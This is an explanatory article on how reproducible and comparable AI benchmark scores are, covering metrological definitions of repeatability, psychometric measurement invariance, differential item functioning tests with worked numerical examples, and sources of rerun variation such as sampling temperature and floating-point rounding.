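# Reproducibility and measurement invariance of AI capability evaluations

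## What does it mean to measure the same capability twice?

Reproducibility and measurement invariance make the scores of AI capability evaluations comparable. A capability evaluation gives an AI system a set of tasks, such as exam questions or bugs to fix in a program, and turns the results into a score, often the percentage of tasks passed. A score is reproducible to the extent that it stays the same when another laboratory runs the evaluation, or when the hardware or software around the system changes. Measurement invariance is about whether a score means the same thing for different systems. An evaluation has it when systems of equal ability have the same chance of passing any given task, whoever built them and wherever they run. The idea of reproducibility comes from metrology, the science of measurement, and that of invariance from psychometrics, the statistics of mental and educational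 tests.

AI evaluation has borrowed from both fields only recently, and unevenly. Keller, Steed and Bergman write in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post from the AI center of the US standards agency NIST, that many evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured". Without a precise statement of what the first evaluation measured, nobody can determine whether a second one measured the same thing.

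### The parts of an evaluation

GPQA-Diamond is one of the simplest current benchmarks, with 198 difficult science questions that each have four possible answers. Even so, a score on it depends on a long series of choices. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks on other companies' models, describes these choices one by one.

Measuring the same capability twice starts with identifying the model version. Developers save many snapshots of a model during training, and a product name may cover several of them. Even knowing the weights, the numbers set by training, is not enough to identify the system that answered. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards. Their predecessors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, also shared weights, yet R&D World (2026) listed them at 84.3 and 88.0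 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks. Fable 5 scored lower because it handed a task to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, whenever a safety filter was triggered partway through, so its score reflects the work of two models. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that even professional testers could not readily tell which model they were getting.

Scores can also depend on the host, the company or machine that runs the model and returns its answers. Anyone with enough hardware can serve a model whose weights are public, and many companies do. When Epoch AI ran GPQA-Diamond on different hosts and held everything else constant, the scores differed for every model it tried. Some of the differences arose because hosts refused requests under load, cut answers short, or allowed shorter answers than they advertised. Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times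 and counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed, a stricter rule than it applies to its published results. The score differences therefore reflect both the quality of the answers and the reliability of the service.

Evaluators choose the prompt and the sampling settings. The main sampling setting, temperature, controls how random the model's choice of each next word is. Epoch AI compared four public programs for running GPQA-Diamond. One sets the temperature to 0 by default, two to 0.5 and one to 1.0, and their instructions to the model also differ. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference of about twelve questions. Epoch AI found no statistically significant difference between the settings, and repeated runs of a single implementation varied about as much.

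Tests of agents, which act over many steps, add two more parts. One is the scaffold, the software around the model that supplies prompts, tools and a loop of actions. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults, changing only the scaffold moved the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The other is the environment, the simulated computer in which the agent works. Environments sometimes break, and OpenAI could run only 477 of the 500 problems when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini. A system that passed 70% of those 477 might have passed between 67% and 71% of the full set.

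A grader decides whether each answer counts as correct. For GPQA-Diamond, the grader is a few lines of code that pick out the chosen letter; for programming tasks, it is a suite of tests; for open questions, it is often a second language model, and the choice of model can change the score. Descriptions of graders can also be wrong. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The card had described a change to the grading of the BenchCAD benchmark that the published runs had not yet used, so anyone who followed the description would have run a different test.

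Finally, evaluators differ in how they combine scores. They usually run GPQA-Diamond between 8 and 32 times and report the mean. For its index of many benchmarks, Epoch AI instead takes each model's highest score across hosts and levels of reasoning effort, to capture the upper end of what the model can do. This suits the purpose, but the highest of several noisy scores tends to rise with the number of attempts, which favors models tested often.

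### Item, measurand and latent ability

Any such score summarizes a table of results, which Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, calls the response matrix. The matrix has a row for each system and a column for each item, meaning a single question or task, and each cell records that system's result on that item. The chapter's matrix for SWE-bench Verified has 134 rows and 500 columns. Each row represents a model together with a scaffold, because how the scaffold searches and recovers from errors contributes a good deal to the result. Any ability estimate from such a row therefore partly reflects the scaffold.

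The table leaves open what its numbers measure. Metrologists call the thing being measured the measurand. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the field's standard vocabulary, the VIM, defines it in the entry *measurand* as the "quantity intended to be measured". A measurand's definition includes conditions such as temperature. In the entry's example, the measurand is the length of a steel rod at 20 °C. If the room is at 23 °C, even a perfect ruler gives the wrong length, and the metrologist has to correct for the three-degree difference.

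If the measurand on Terminal-Bench is the performance of the Mythos 5 weights without safeguards, a run on Fable 5 takes place under the wrong conditions, like measuring steel in a warm room. An engineer can correct the steel measurement because steel expands by a known amount per degree. No comparable law converts a score of 84.3 into 88.0, so the evaluator has to run the test again.

Measurands for an AI system can be narrow or broad. A score measures a narrow one, such as "the share of these 198 questions that this model answers correctly, with this prompt, on this host", almost by definition. "Ability at scientific reasoning" is a broad, latent ability, which evaluators don't observe directly but infer from performance on many items. Keller and colleagues describe the usual slip between the two, in which an evaluator measures accuracy on a set of mathematics problems and then makes a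 claim about mathematical reasoning. Small changes of format can also change the measurand. In one version of BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the model completes a piece of code, and in another it follows instructions written in words. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that the same model scores differently on the same items in the two versions, because the prompt format changes which capability the test measures.

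### Repeatability and reproducibility

Repeatability and reproducibility are both forms of measurement precision, which the third edition of JCGM's vocabulary (2008) describes as closeness of agreement between repeated measurements of the same or similar objects under specified conditions. Repeatability is ["measurement precision under a set of repeatability conditions"], meaning that the procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and place stay the same and little time passes between measurements. Reproducibility is precision when such conditions differ. A note to the definition of reproducibility conditions adds that a specification should give both the changed and the unchanged conditions, as far as is practical. ISO/IEC's draft *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), on which standards bodies voted between April and July 2026, keeps both terms.

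Repeatability and reproducibility come in degrees, so saying only that an AI evaluation result "reproduced" leaves out how closely the results agreed. Neither can be given a value until someone lists the conditions of measurement.

Researchers in language technology had been using the words quite differently. Belz, in *A Metrological Perspective on Reproducibility in NLP* (2022), collected definitions from across the field, found that no two fully agreed, and proposed to adopt the metrologists' own. In Belz's notation a measurement M takes a measurand m, an object O, a time t and a set of conditions C, and returns a value v:

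M : (m, O, t, C) → v

Repeatability, R₀, is the precision of the values v₁ … vₙ when only t varies. Reproducibility, R, is their precision when at least one condition in C varies as well. The vocabulary prescribes no single formula for precision, so Belz chose the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, with a correction for small samples:

CV* = (1 + 1/(4n)) × s* / |mean|

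Here s* is an unbiased estimate of the standard deviation, and Belz reports the result as a percentage. In the first phase of the procedure, the evaluator repeats the measurement with every known condition fixed, and keeps finding and fixing more conditions until the remaining spread is acceptably small. In the second phase, the evaluator varies chosen conditions and computes the spread again.

Belz tried the method on programs that grade essays by language learners. The original study and four later teams had together published eight scores for each program. A program that relied on the grammatical structure of sentences had a CV* of 4.5, while one that used embeddings (numerical representations of words) had a CV* of 17.03. Belz concluded that embeddings were particularly hard to reproduce. But most of the variation in the embedding program's results comes from one score. Seven of the eight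 lie between 0.658 and 0.693, and the eighth, 0.391, comes from the one team that wrote its own code. Without that score, CV* falls to about 2.5, so the problem may lie in that team's code rather than in embeddings generally. CV* can show that results vary, but finding the cause requires the list of conditions.

Two cautions apply when evaluators use the formula on AI benchmarks. First, the coefficient depends on whether they report accuracy or error rate. An accuracy of 95% with a standard deviation of two points gives a coefficient of about 2%, while the same runs reported as a 5% error rate give 40%. Second, Belz estimates the effect of changed conditions as the difference between the coefficients from the two phases, but independent sources of variation add as variances. If the coefficient is 3% under fixed conditions and 5% under varied ones, the change accounts for 4%, while subtraction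 gives 2%.

There is still a strong case for measuring how closely scores agree, rather than only whether they match. In an earlier survey, Belz and colleagues compared 513 pairs of original and reproduced scores and found that only 14% were exactly equal. Of the reproductions that differed, 60% were worse than the original, compared with the roughly 50% expected by chance. To Belz, this suggests a tendency to publish the better results.

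### Three senses of "the same result"

An evaluator who reports getting the same result again may mean that the outputs are identical, that the scores agree within error, or that the scores measure the same quantity. People easily confuse these claims, but each requires different evidence.

A text comparison shows whether two runs produced identical outputs. Identical outputs receive identical scores if the grader is consistent, but different outputs can also receive the same score. For example, two runs may both pass 150 of 198 questions and fail on different ones. Agreement within error is a statistical claim that requires an estimate of how much scores vary when nothing has changed. Agreement between scores, however close, cannot establish whether they measure the same quantity (the measurand).

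A made-up example shows that scores can be precise without measuring the intended capability, or can measure it imprecisely. A laboratory writes 100 equally hard questions to measure mathematical reasoning. System A saw 60 of them during training and recites the answers; it solves 20 of the other 40. System B saw none, and solves 39 of the 60 and 26 of the 40. Both run without any randomness. A second laboratory has a test of 20 questions and two systems, X and Y, of equal ability but from different developers. Each system has an even chance of answering each question correctly, independently in every run.

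| System | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean of many runs | Expected score on unseen questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| B | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| X | 60% | 45% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Y | 40% | 55% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A beats B by 15 points in every run, and would do so in any laboratory, although B is the better reasoner. The score is perfectly repeatable but measures the wrong thing. The scores of X and Y vary between runs with a standard deviation of √(20 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 2.2 questions, which is 11 points, so either can come out well ahead in a single run. The test is still invariant between them, because equal ability gives an equal chance of success on every item. Averaging 100 runs would reduce this standard deviation to about one point, but it would not correct the comparison of A with B.

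Epoch AI found a case where matching results were misleading. The model gpt-oss 120B has three levels of reasoning effort, but one host, Amazon Bedrock, did not correctly receive that setting from the service that forwarded the requests. The model performed the same at all three levels, which could be mistaken for stability even though at least two of the three labels were wrong.

### Rerun, change of setting, change of system

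Evaluators compare scores in three situations. In the first, they rerun the same system on the same items under the same conditions, and the spread of the scores is what metrologists call repeatability. In the second, they keep the system but change the host, the scaffold, or the wording or language of the questions. Reproducibility covers the spread of these scores, but a new setting may also change the quantity being measured. In the third, they give the same items to two different models and interpret the gap in scores as a difference in ability. The metrological definitions are of little help here because they concern repeated measurements of the same or similar objects, so this comparison needs measurement invariance.

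Release decisions depend on all three. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but that it fell short of the next threshold, at which it could substitute for rare experts. The company held this view "with some uncertainty" and released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. When a model is near such a threshold, ordinary variation between reruns can put a test result on either side of it. A poor scaffold or a faulty host can also hide an ability that users with a better setup will find.

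The same problem affects rankings, where the margins are smaller. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranked one configuration of that model, "Max, Default Fallback", first in its intelligence index. Belz points out that if reproductions of one system differ by more than the margin of a new record, nobody can tell whether the record reflects a better method. In R&D World's Terminal-Bench figures, Fable 5 led OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by only 0.9 points, and GPT-5.5 ran with OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex CLI. Fable 5 trailed Mythos 5, which has the same weights, by 3.7 points.

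## What must hold for two scores to be comparable, and how is it tested?

Fable 5's lead of 0.9 points over GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench is evidence of greater ability only if, at equal ability, both models would be equally likely to solve each task. If a few tasks suit one developer's training data or scaffold, the lead may come from those tasks. Psychometricians face the same problem when they compare the scores of men and women, or of speakers of different languages, and AI evaluators can borrow their definition of comparability and most of their tests for it. In both fields, the main obstacle is that nobody can observe ability directly.

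### Meredith's definition

The standard definition comes from the psychometrician William Meredith, who credited it to earlier work by Mellenbergh. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, calls a set of scores measurement invariant if

F(X | ability, group) = F(X | ability)

X stands for the item scores, which on a benchmark are one system's passes and failures. The vertical bar means "given". "Ability" is the latent ability, or abilities, that the items measure. "Group" is whatever might affect the scores at equal ability. In psychology it is often sex or native language; for AI systems it could be the developer, the host or the wording of the prompt. F is the distribution function, the probability that the scores are no higher than any chosen values. The equation has to hold at every level of ability and in every group, so once an evaluator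 knows a system's ability, learning its group should not improve the prediction of its scores.

For a whole test, this requires more than equal chances of passing each item, because F covers the items jointly. If a faulty tool makes one group fail many tasks at once, the equation may not hold even if every task has the same pass rate in both groups.

Under this definition, two developers' models can have different average scores on a perfectly invariant test, because one developer's models may be more able. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026), a review of the statistical methods, distinguishes such real differences in ability, which the field calls "impact", from differential item functioning (DIF), where equally able members of two groups have different chances of answering an item correctly.

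Invariance also depends on the choice of groups. Meredith notes that a test that is invariant between men and women may no longer be invariant once a researcher divides each sex by age. Similarly, a benchmark could be invariant between two developers' models but not between two scaffolds. Meredith regards invariance as a useful idealization whose truth "can never be finally established in practice".

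### What each level of invariance permits

Researchers cannot compare whole distributions at every level of an ability they do not observe, so they assume a statistical model and compare its parameters between groups. The simplest is the linear factor model, which Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, use to explain invariance for language models. For each item it says

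X = intercept + loading × ability + noise

The intercept is the expected score when ability is zero. Researchers set zero by convention, usually at one group's average ability. The loading is the number of points that each additional unit of ability adds to the expected score. The noise is everything else that affects the score, including luck and any skill that only this item requires.

Invariance comes in levels, each adding a requirement to the one before. The table follows the review *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023), except for the last entry, which reflects Meredith's argument.

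| Level | What must be equal in all groups | Comparison it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items reflect the ability | None |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How ability relates to other quantities |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Also average ability |
| Strict | Also the variance of the noise | Also how often equally able members reach a cutoff |

Suppose, for example, that each task is worth up to ten points, and that on one task the first developer's models score 2 + 3 × ability on average, while the second's score 4 + 3 × ability. The loadings are equal, so a unit of ability adds three points in either group. If the loadings are equal on every task, a researcher can compare how fast ability rises with training compute at the two developers. But the intercepts differ, so the second developer's models score two points higher on this task at the same ability. Comparing the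 two developers' average scores requires equal intercepts as well.

Now suppose the expected score is 5 in both groups and a score of 8 or higher triggers extra safeguards. If the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, about one in 700 systems at this ability reaches the cutoff. With a standard deviation of three points, about one in six does. Meredith made this argument about choosing among job applicants and concluded that strict invariance is essential for anyone who uses tests in practice. Leitgöb and colleagues report that most applied studies do not check for strict invariance, because comparisons of group averages don't depend on it.

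Leaderboards, however, compare individual systems. Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, shows that even under scalar invariance, two members of different groups with the same total score can differ in expected ability. The difference is

κ(1 − ω₂) + (ω₂ − ω₁) × C

Here κ is the second group's mean ability minus the first's, ω₁ and ω₂ are the shares of the variation in total scores that ability explains in each group, and C is the shared score, converted to units of ability and measured from the first group's mean. Suppose ω is 0.8 in both groups and the second group's mean is half a standard deviation higher. Then two systems with the same score, one from each group, differ in expected ability by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 standard deviations, because a good score from the weaker group is more likely to be partly luck. If ω is 0.95, the difference falls to 0.025, so the problem is small for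 tests with little noise.

### Item response theory and a reversed ranking

Most benchmark items allow only a pass or a fail. A straight line fits such data badly, since at high enough ability it predicts a chance above 100%. Item response theory (IRT) uses an S-shaped curve instead. In its two-parameter model, the chance P of passing an item is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the system's ability, and exp means the number e raised to the power in the parentheses. The difficulty b is the ability at which the chance of passing is exactly 50%. The discrimination a sets how steeply the chance rises around that point. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) estimates the abilities of language models in this way, and so takes account of differences between items that plain accuracy ignores.

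The two models are closely related. Discrimination (a) corresponds to the loading, and difficulty (b) corresponds to the intercept with its sign reversed. Reise, Widaman and Pugh (1993), in *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory*, used both models to test whether mood ratings from Minnesota and China were comparable. In IRT terms, an item is invariant if a and b are the same in every group. If only b differs, one group has the advantage at every level of ability (uniform DIF). If a differs, the size of the advantage changes with ability, and the advantage may switch from one group to the other (non-uniform DIF).

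A few such items can reverse a ranking. Take a test of ten items, and let all of them have a = 1 and b = 0 for system P, whose ability is 0.2. Its chance on each item is 1/(1 + exp(−0.2)), or 0.55, so its expected score is 55%. System Q has ability 0. For Q, three of the items are easier, with b = −1.5, perhaps because its training data contained similar ones. Its chance is 0.82 on those three and 0.50 on the other seven:

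(3 × 0.818 + 7 × 0.5)/10 = 59.5%

Q ranks first although P has higher ability. Two easier items would have been enough to put Q first, since Q would then score 56.4%. An evaluator who assumed b = 0 throughout would estimate Q's ability at about 0.39, nearly twice P's.

A longer test with the same share of easier items would not correct the error, any more than averaging more runs would.

### Testing with multi-group factor analysis

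Researchers usually test the levels by fitting the factor model to all groups at once, several times, adding a restriction each time. In the first fit, the configural step, they let each group have its own loadings and intercepts and check that the model describes the data acceptably. They then require the loadings to be equal across groups, then the intercepts as well, and sometimes the noise variances too. Each restriction makes the fit somewhat worse. If one makes it much worse, the data contradict that restriction, and the researchers stop at the previous level.

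Researchers measure the deterioration in several ways. The chi-square statistic (χ²) measures the distance between the model and the data, and a significance test shows whether it has grown by more than chance would explain. Leitgöb and colleagues describe this test as often too restrictive and sensitive to sample size: in a large sample even a trivial difference is significant. Many researchers therefore prefer the comparative fit index, or CFI, which compares the model with a baseline in which the items are unrelated:

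CFI = 1 − (χ² − df)/(χ²₀ − df₀)

The zeros mark the baseline model. Degrees of freedom (df) are the number of ways the data could contradict a model. A CFI of 1 means a perfect fit. By a common rule, a restriction is acceptable if it lowers the CFI by no more than about 0.01.

The two measures can disagree. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) had language models simulate people answering a questionnaire and tested invariance between the simulated men and women. The configural model had a CFI of 0.954. Requiring equal loadings lowered it to 0.953, which easily passes the rule, but raised χ² by 36.9 for 19 degrees of freedom, which a standard significance test would reject at the 1% level. Requiring equal intercepts lowered the CFI to 0.932 and raised χ² by another 272.6. Scalar invariance fails on both measures, so the average scores of simulated men and women are not comparable.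 Adding equal noise variances lowered the CFI by only another 0.001, but this does not make the averages comparable, because the model still includes the rejected equal intercepts.

Fit measures can disagree even more sharply. Braeken and van Laar, in *Assessing the Measurement Equivalence of a set of Items*, analyzed three texts that children read aloud, scored by the number of words read correctly in a minute. They compared items rather than groups, but the statistics are the same. With equal loadings for the three texts, the CFI was 0.975, good by the usual standards, but the RMSEA, which reflects misfit per degree of freedom, was 0.254, far above the usual target of about 0.06. The χ² test rejected this model and every stricter one. Yet the texts differed little in practice. The loadings of two of them were about 6% below and 5% above the average, and the estimated mean of about 68 words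 varied by less than half a word across the models. Braeken and van Laar therefore recommend reporting how large the differences are, in units readers can interpret.

A more basic problem for AI benchmarks is that the method needs many more test takers than items. The response matrix for SWE-bench Verified has far fewer systems than items, and dividing the systems into groups leaves even fewer in each. Evaluators can combine items into a few subscores and analyze those, but then they can't analyze individual items.

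### Testing one item at a time

Differential item functioning (DIF) tests examine one item at a time and need less data. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) gives the example of a mathematics benchmark in which some formulas are written in LaTeX. Proprietary models may have seen more LaTeX in training than open ones. If so, they will do better on those items than open models of equal mathematical ability.

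The Mantel-Haenszel test is the most widely used. The evaluator sorts the systems into bands by total score, which stands in for ability, and compares the groups within each band. The table below gives invented results for 120 AI models on one item.

| Total score | Group 1 passed | Group 1 failed | Group 2 passed | Group 2 failed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | 8 | 12 | 18 | 2.67 |
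| Middle | 10 | 10 | 14 | 6 | 2.33 |
| High | 24 | 6 | 9 | 1 | 2.25 |

Group 1 has a higher overall pass rate on the item, 60% against 58%, but Group 2 does better within every band. Group 1 leads overall only because more of its models are in the high band.

The odds of passing are the number of passes divided by the number of failures, and the odds ratio divides Group 2's odds by Group 1's. To combine the bands, the evaluator multiplies Group 2's passes by Group 1's failures in each band, divides by the number of models in the band, and adds up the results. The same calculation with Group 2's failures and Group 1's passes goes below the line:

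α = (12×8/40 + 14×10/40 + 9×6/40) / (18×2/40 + 6×10/40 + 1×24/40) = 7.25/3.00 = 2.42

A ratio of 1 would mean no DIF. Here, at equal total scores, Group 2's odds of passing are about 2.4 times Group 1's.

Because it pools the bands, the Mantel-Haenszel test can miss an item that favors one group at low ability and the other at high ability. Logistic regression covers this case. It predicts the logarithm of the odds:

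log(P/(1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁θ + β₂g + β₃θg

θ is again the total score or another stand-in for ability, and g is 0 for Group 1 and 1 for Group 2. The evaluator first fits the equation with only the first two terms, then adds the third and fourth one at a time, checking each time whether the predictions improve more than chance would explain. A nonzero β₂ indicates uniform DIF, and a nonzero β₃ indicates non-uniform DIF. For example, if β₂ = 0.5 and β₃ = −0.5, Group 2 has an advantage at θ = 0, no advantage or disadvantage at θ = 1, and a disadvantage at θ = 2.

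Testing every item also produces false alarms. At the usual 5% level, 500 perfectly invariant items would yield about 25 significant results.

### Why finding no difference is not enough

The odds ratio of 2.42 in the table is not statistically significant. Its p-value is between 0.07 and 0.10, depending on the version of the test, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.94 to 6.2. An evaluator who treated "not significant" as "invariant" would accept an item that may well give one group more than twice the odds of a correct answer. The result is also consistent with no DIF, and 120 models are too few for the test to distinguish between these possibilities.

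Real comparisons often have fewer models. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of a safety benchmark, could compare only 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic, and no other named developer had enough models for an item-level test. Sühr and colleagues count about 4,500 models on one public leaderboard, but many derive from a few common ancestors, so they carry less information than 4,500 independent ones would.

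To show that a difference is negligible, an evaluator needs an equivalence test. This test starts from the hypothesis that the difference is large enough to matter and looks for evidence against it, whereas an ordinary test starts from the hypothesis that there is no difference. The evaluator first fixes a margin, the largest difference that would be harmless, and then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference beyond the margin in each direction. Both tests succeed at the 5% level when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin, so the evaluator can just compute that interval.

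Suppose the evaluator accepts odds ratios between 1/1.5 and 1.5, the limits that Truong and Koyejo use to flag items in a simulation. In the invented table, the 90% interval runs from 1.1 to 5.3, so the item fails the equivalence test by a wide margin. The ordinary test found no significant difference either, so the data are inconclusive. Even if the estimate had been exactly 1, the evaluator would have needed roughly 400 models to get the interval inside the limits.

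Choosing a margin means judging how large a difference would matter. An odds ratio of 1.5 raises a 50% chance of passing an item to 60%. If one item in ten shifts this much, the expected total score rises by one percentage point, which may be harmless, but the same shift on every item raises it by ten points, more than enough to reverse most rankings. An evaluator therefore needs a margin for the whole test as well as for single items.

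### The circularity problem

All of these tests compare systems of equal ability, but the evaluator must estimate ability from the same items being tested for bias. If three items favor Group 2, they also raise its total scores. The Mantel-Haenszel test then matches Group 2 models with more capable models from Group 1, which makes the favored items look less biased than they are and makes unbiased items appear to favor Group 1. Leaving the studied item out of the total removes only that item's bias from the matching.

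If a statistician adds a constant c to the ability of everyone in Group 2 and makes each item harder for that group by a × c on the log-odds scale, the two changes cancel and every predicted response stays the same. Wallin and Huang illustrate this with five items that all have a = 1. The table shows how much easier each item is for Group 2, under two assumptions about which items are sound.

| Assumption | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Group 2's mean ability |
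|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items 1 to 3 are sound | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Item 5 is sound | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

In the first row, two items favor Group 2, and the two groups have the same average ability. In the second, four items disadvantage Group 2, and its average ability is considerably higher than Group 1's. Both rows predict exactly the same answers, so no amount of data can show which is correct.

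If one developer's training made every task on a benchmark easier by the same amount, without improving the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, the results would therefore be indistinguishable from those of a more able model. Differences between items are easier to detect. Wallin and Huang note that the gaps between items 4 and 5 and between items 1 and 5 are the same in both rows. Such a gap shows that two items behave differently across the groups, but not which item causes the difference.

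### Anchor items and partial invariance

The classic solution is to find at least one item, called an anchor, that evaluators have reasons outside the data to consider invariant. To fix a common scale, they force the anchor's parameters to be equal in both groups, and then they test the remaining items. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items*, explain why one anchor can be enough. If DIF is uniform, there are at least three items and the groups are large, the only ambiguity in their model is the shift by a constant, which one invariant item removes.

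Evaluators want several anchors because one item places the groups on the scale only imprecisely. But each added anchor may be biased, and a biased anchor spreads its bias to the other items, as the second row of the table shows. For AI systems, unpublished tasks written after training might serve as anchors when the concern is memorized answers. They would be less convincing when the concern is LaTeX or a developer's own scaffold, because new tasks can favor one group in those ways too.

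Partial invariance applies the same idea to factor analysis. The researcher lets the loadings and intercepts of suspect items differ between groups and keeps the rest equal. Leitgöb and colleagues credit Byrne and others with proposing that two items with equal loadings and intercepts are enough. Some later studies found this inadequate, while a simulation by Pokropek and others found that partial invariance works under a range of conditions. Chen and colleagues are wary of relying on so few items, because the comparison is invalid if either of the two is biased.

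When researchers don't know which items are unbiased, they often try to identify them from the data. In a procedure called purification, they test all items, remove those that appear biased, estimate ability again from the rest, and repeat until the selection stops changing. Biased items can mask one another's bias or make unbiased items look biased. Wallin and Huang warn that a stable selection does not prove that its items are invariant.

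Chen and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require selecting anchor items. Among the descriptions that fit the data equally well, it picks the one with the smallest total differential item functioning (DIF), ignoring signs. If all items discriminate equally and more than half are free of DIF, this always finds the right description. Unlike purification, it also gives valid p-values and confidence intervals.

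In the ten-item example, the ranking of P and Q depends on the rule's assumption, which the responses cannot test. Suppose P and Q each stand for a large group of identical systems. Q's advantage is 1.5 on three items and 0 on seven. Chen and colleagues' rule uses the median advantage, 0, as the reference point, which puts Q's ability at 0, correctly below P's 0.2. Another common rule makes the DIF effects average zero. The average advantage is 0.45, so this rule puts Q's ability at 0.45, above P's, and makes the seven sound items appear biased against Q.

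The assumption that most items are sound is not always safe. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) used anchors and found significant differential item functioning (DIF) between English and Swahili in 63% of the tested items on a mathematics benchmark, and between English and Telugu in the same share.

Other methods don't require parameters to be exactly equal across groups. Bayesian approximate invariance allows every parameter to differ but assumes in advance that the differences are small, for example with a mean of zero and a variance of 0.01. According to Leitgöb and colleagues, it works well when there are many groups and many small differences that cancel out. When the differences are large or systematic, it pulls the parameters of deviant items toward the average and distorts those of invariant items. Alignment is suited to cases where most parameters are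 equal and a few differ a lot.

### Is full invariance necessary?

Psychometricians disagree about how much invariance a comparison needs. Wu, Li and Zumbo, like Meredith, treat strict invariance as necessary for comparability. Leitgöb and colleagues accept full or partial scalar invariance for comparing averages. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) applies a similar standard to language models, treating direct comparisons between groups as uninterpretable until researchers have shown scalar invariance, or its counterpart for answers in ordered categories.

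Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2023), in *Why full, partial, or approximate measurement invariance are not a prerequisite*, reject this requirement. They argue that when items behave differently in two groups, the difference between the groups can be defined in more than one way, and there is no good reason to prefer the definition implied by partial invariance to those implied by alignment or other methods. In the ten-item example, Q's ability is 0 on one definition and 0.45 on another. Partial invariance in effect ignores the three items on which Q does unusually well. That is reasonable if Q memorized the answers, but if Q learned a technique that real tasks also require, it discards part of the ability the evaluator set out to measure. The choice depends on why the items are easier for Q, which can't be determined from a table of passes and failures.

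Some evidence also supports relaxing the requirement. Bratt's *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* used survey answers about social and political trust from 546,954 people in 39 countries, and found that countries' simple average scores were practically indistinguishable from scores based on approximate invariance. This suggests that the more complex method adds little, but it is weaker evidence that the countries' scores are comparable. Both sets of scores come from the same questions, so a bias that affected all the questions in one country would appear in both. The finding also may not carry over to benchmark rankings, which compare single systems, often a point or two apart, while each national average combines the answers of thousands of people.

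The critics are right that an evaluator can report a useful comparison without invariance, provided the claim is narrow enough. Sühr and colleagues accept leaderboards as a way to compare models on a particular dataset, and object only when someone reads the scores as measurements of a trait such as intelligence. Q can be expected to pass more of these ten items than P, whatever the reason, and someone whose work consists of just such items would do better to choose Q. Concluding that Q is the more capable system requires invariance, or a well-founded account of where invariance fails. Invariance alone would not be enough, because if both systems had memorized the same answers, the test could be perfectly invariant and still measure memory.

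## Why does the same model score differently when rerun?

Item response theory assigns a system a probability of passing each item rather than a fixed result. An evaluator can send a language model the same question twice, with the same settings, and get one right answer and one wrong one. Some of this variation comes from deliberate randomness in how models generate text, which evaluators can often switch off. The rest comes from rounding in the hardware, the environment an agent works in, and sometimes the grader.

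### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a number z for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it converts these numbers into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature. The software draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts the next step. Suppose two tokens have z = 2 and z = 1, and all others are negligible. The first then has a 73% chance at T = 1 and an 88% chance at T = 0.5. As T approaches 0, its chance approaches 100%. The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so at that setting the software always takes the most probable token. Engineers call this greedy decoding.

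Greedy decoding (temperature 0) often produces different text when rerun, even though it involves no random draw. *Randomness in large language models* (Vilhuber, 2026) lists three other causes of variation: silent updates to the model, numerical rounding, and expert routing, the step in some models that sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. Temperature 0 removes none of them, and some services don't let users set the temperature.

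### From a rounding error to a different word

The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total, because computers store most numbers with a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. If a computer keeps three digits, 1000 + 4 is 1004, which rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different totals.

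A language model adds up thousands of products for each number it computes, often in a format called BF16 that keeps only two or three significant digits, so the order of addition can change the result. Thinking Machines Lab found that varying outputs are not mainly caused by the unpredictable order in which the cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish their parts of a sum, although this is a common explanation. Its engineers multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, and every result was identical to the last bit. Some GPU operations depend on which core finishes first, but the computation that produces a token normally contains none of them.

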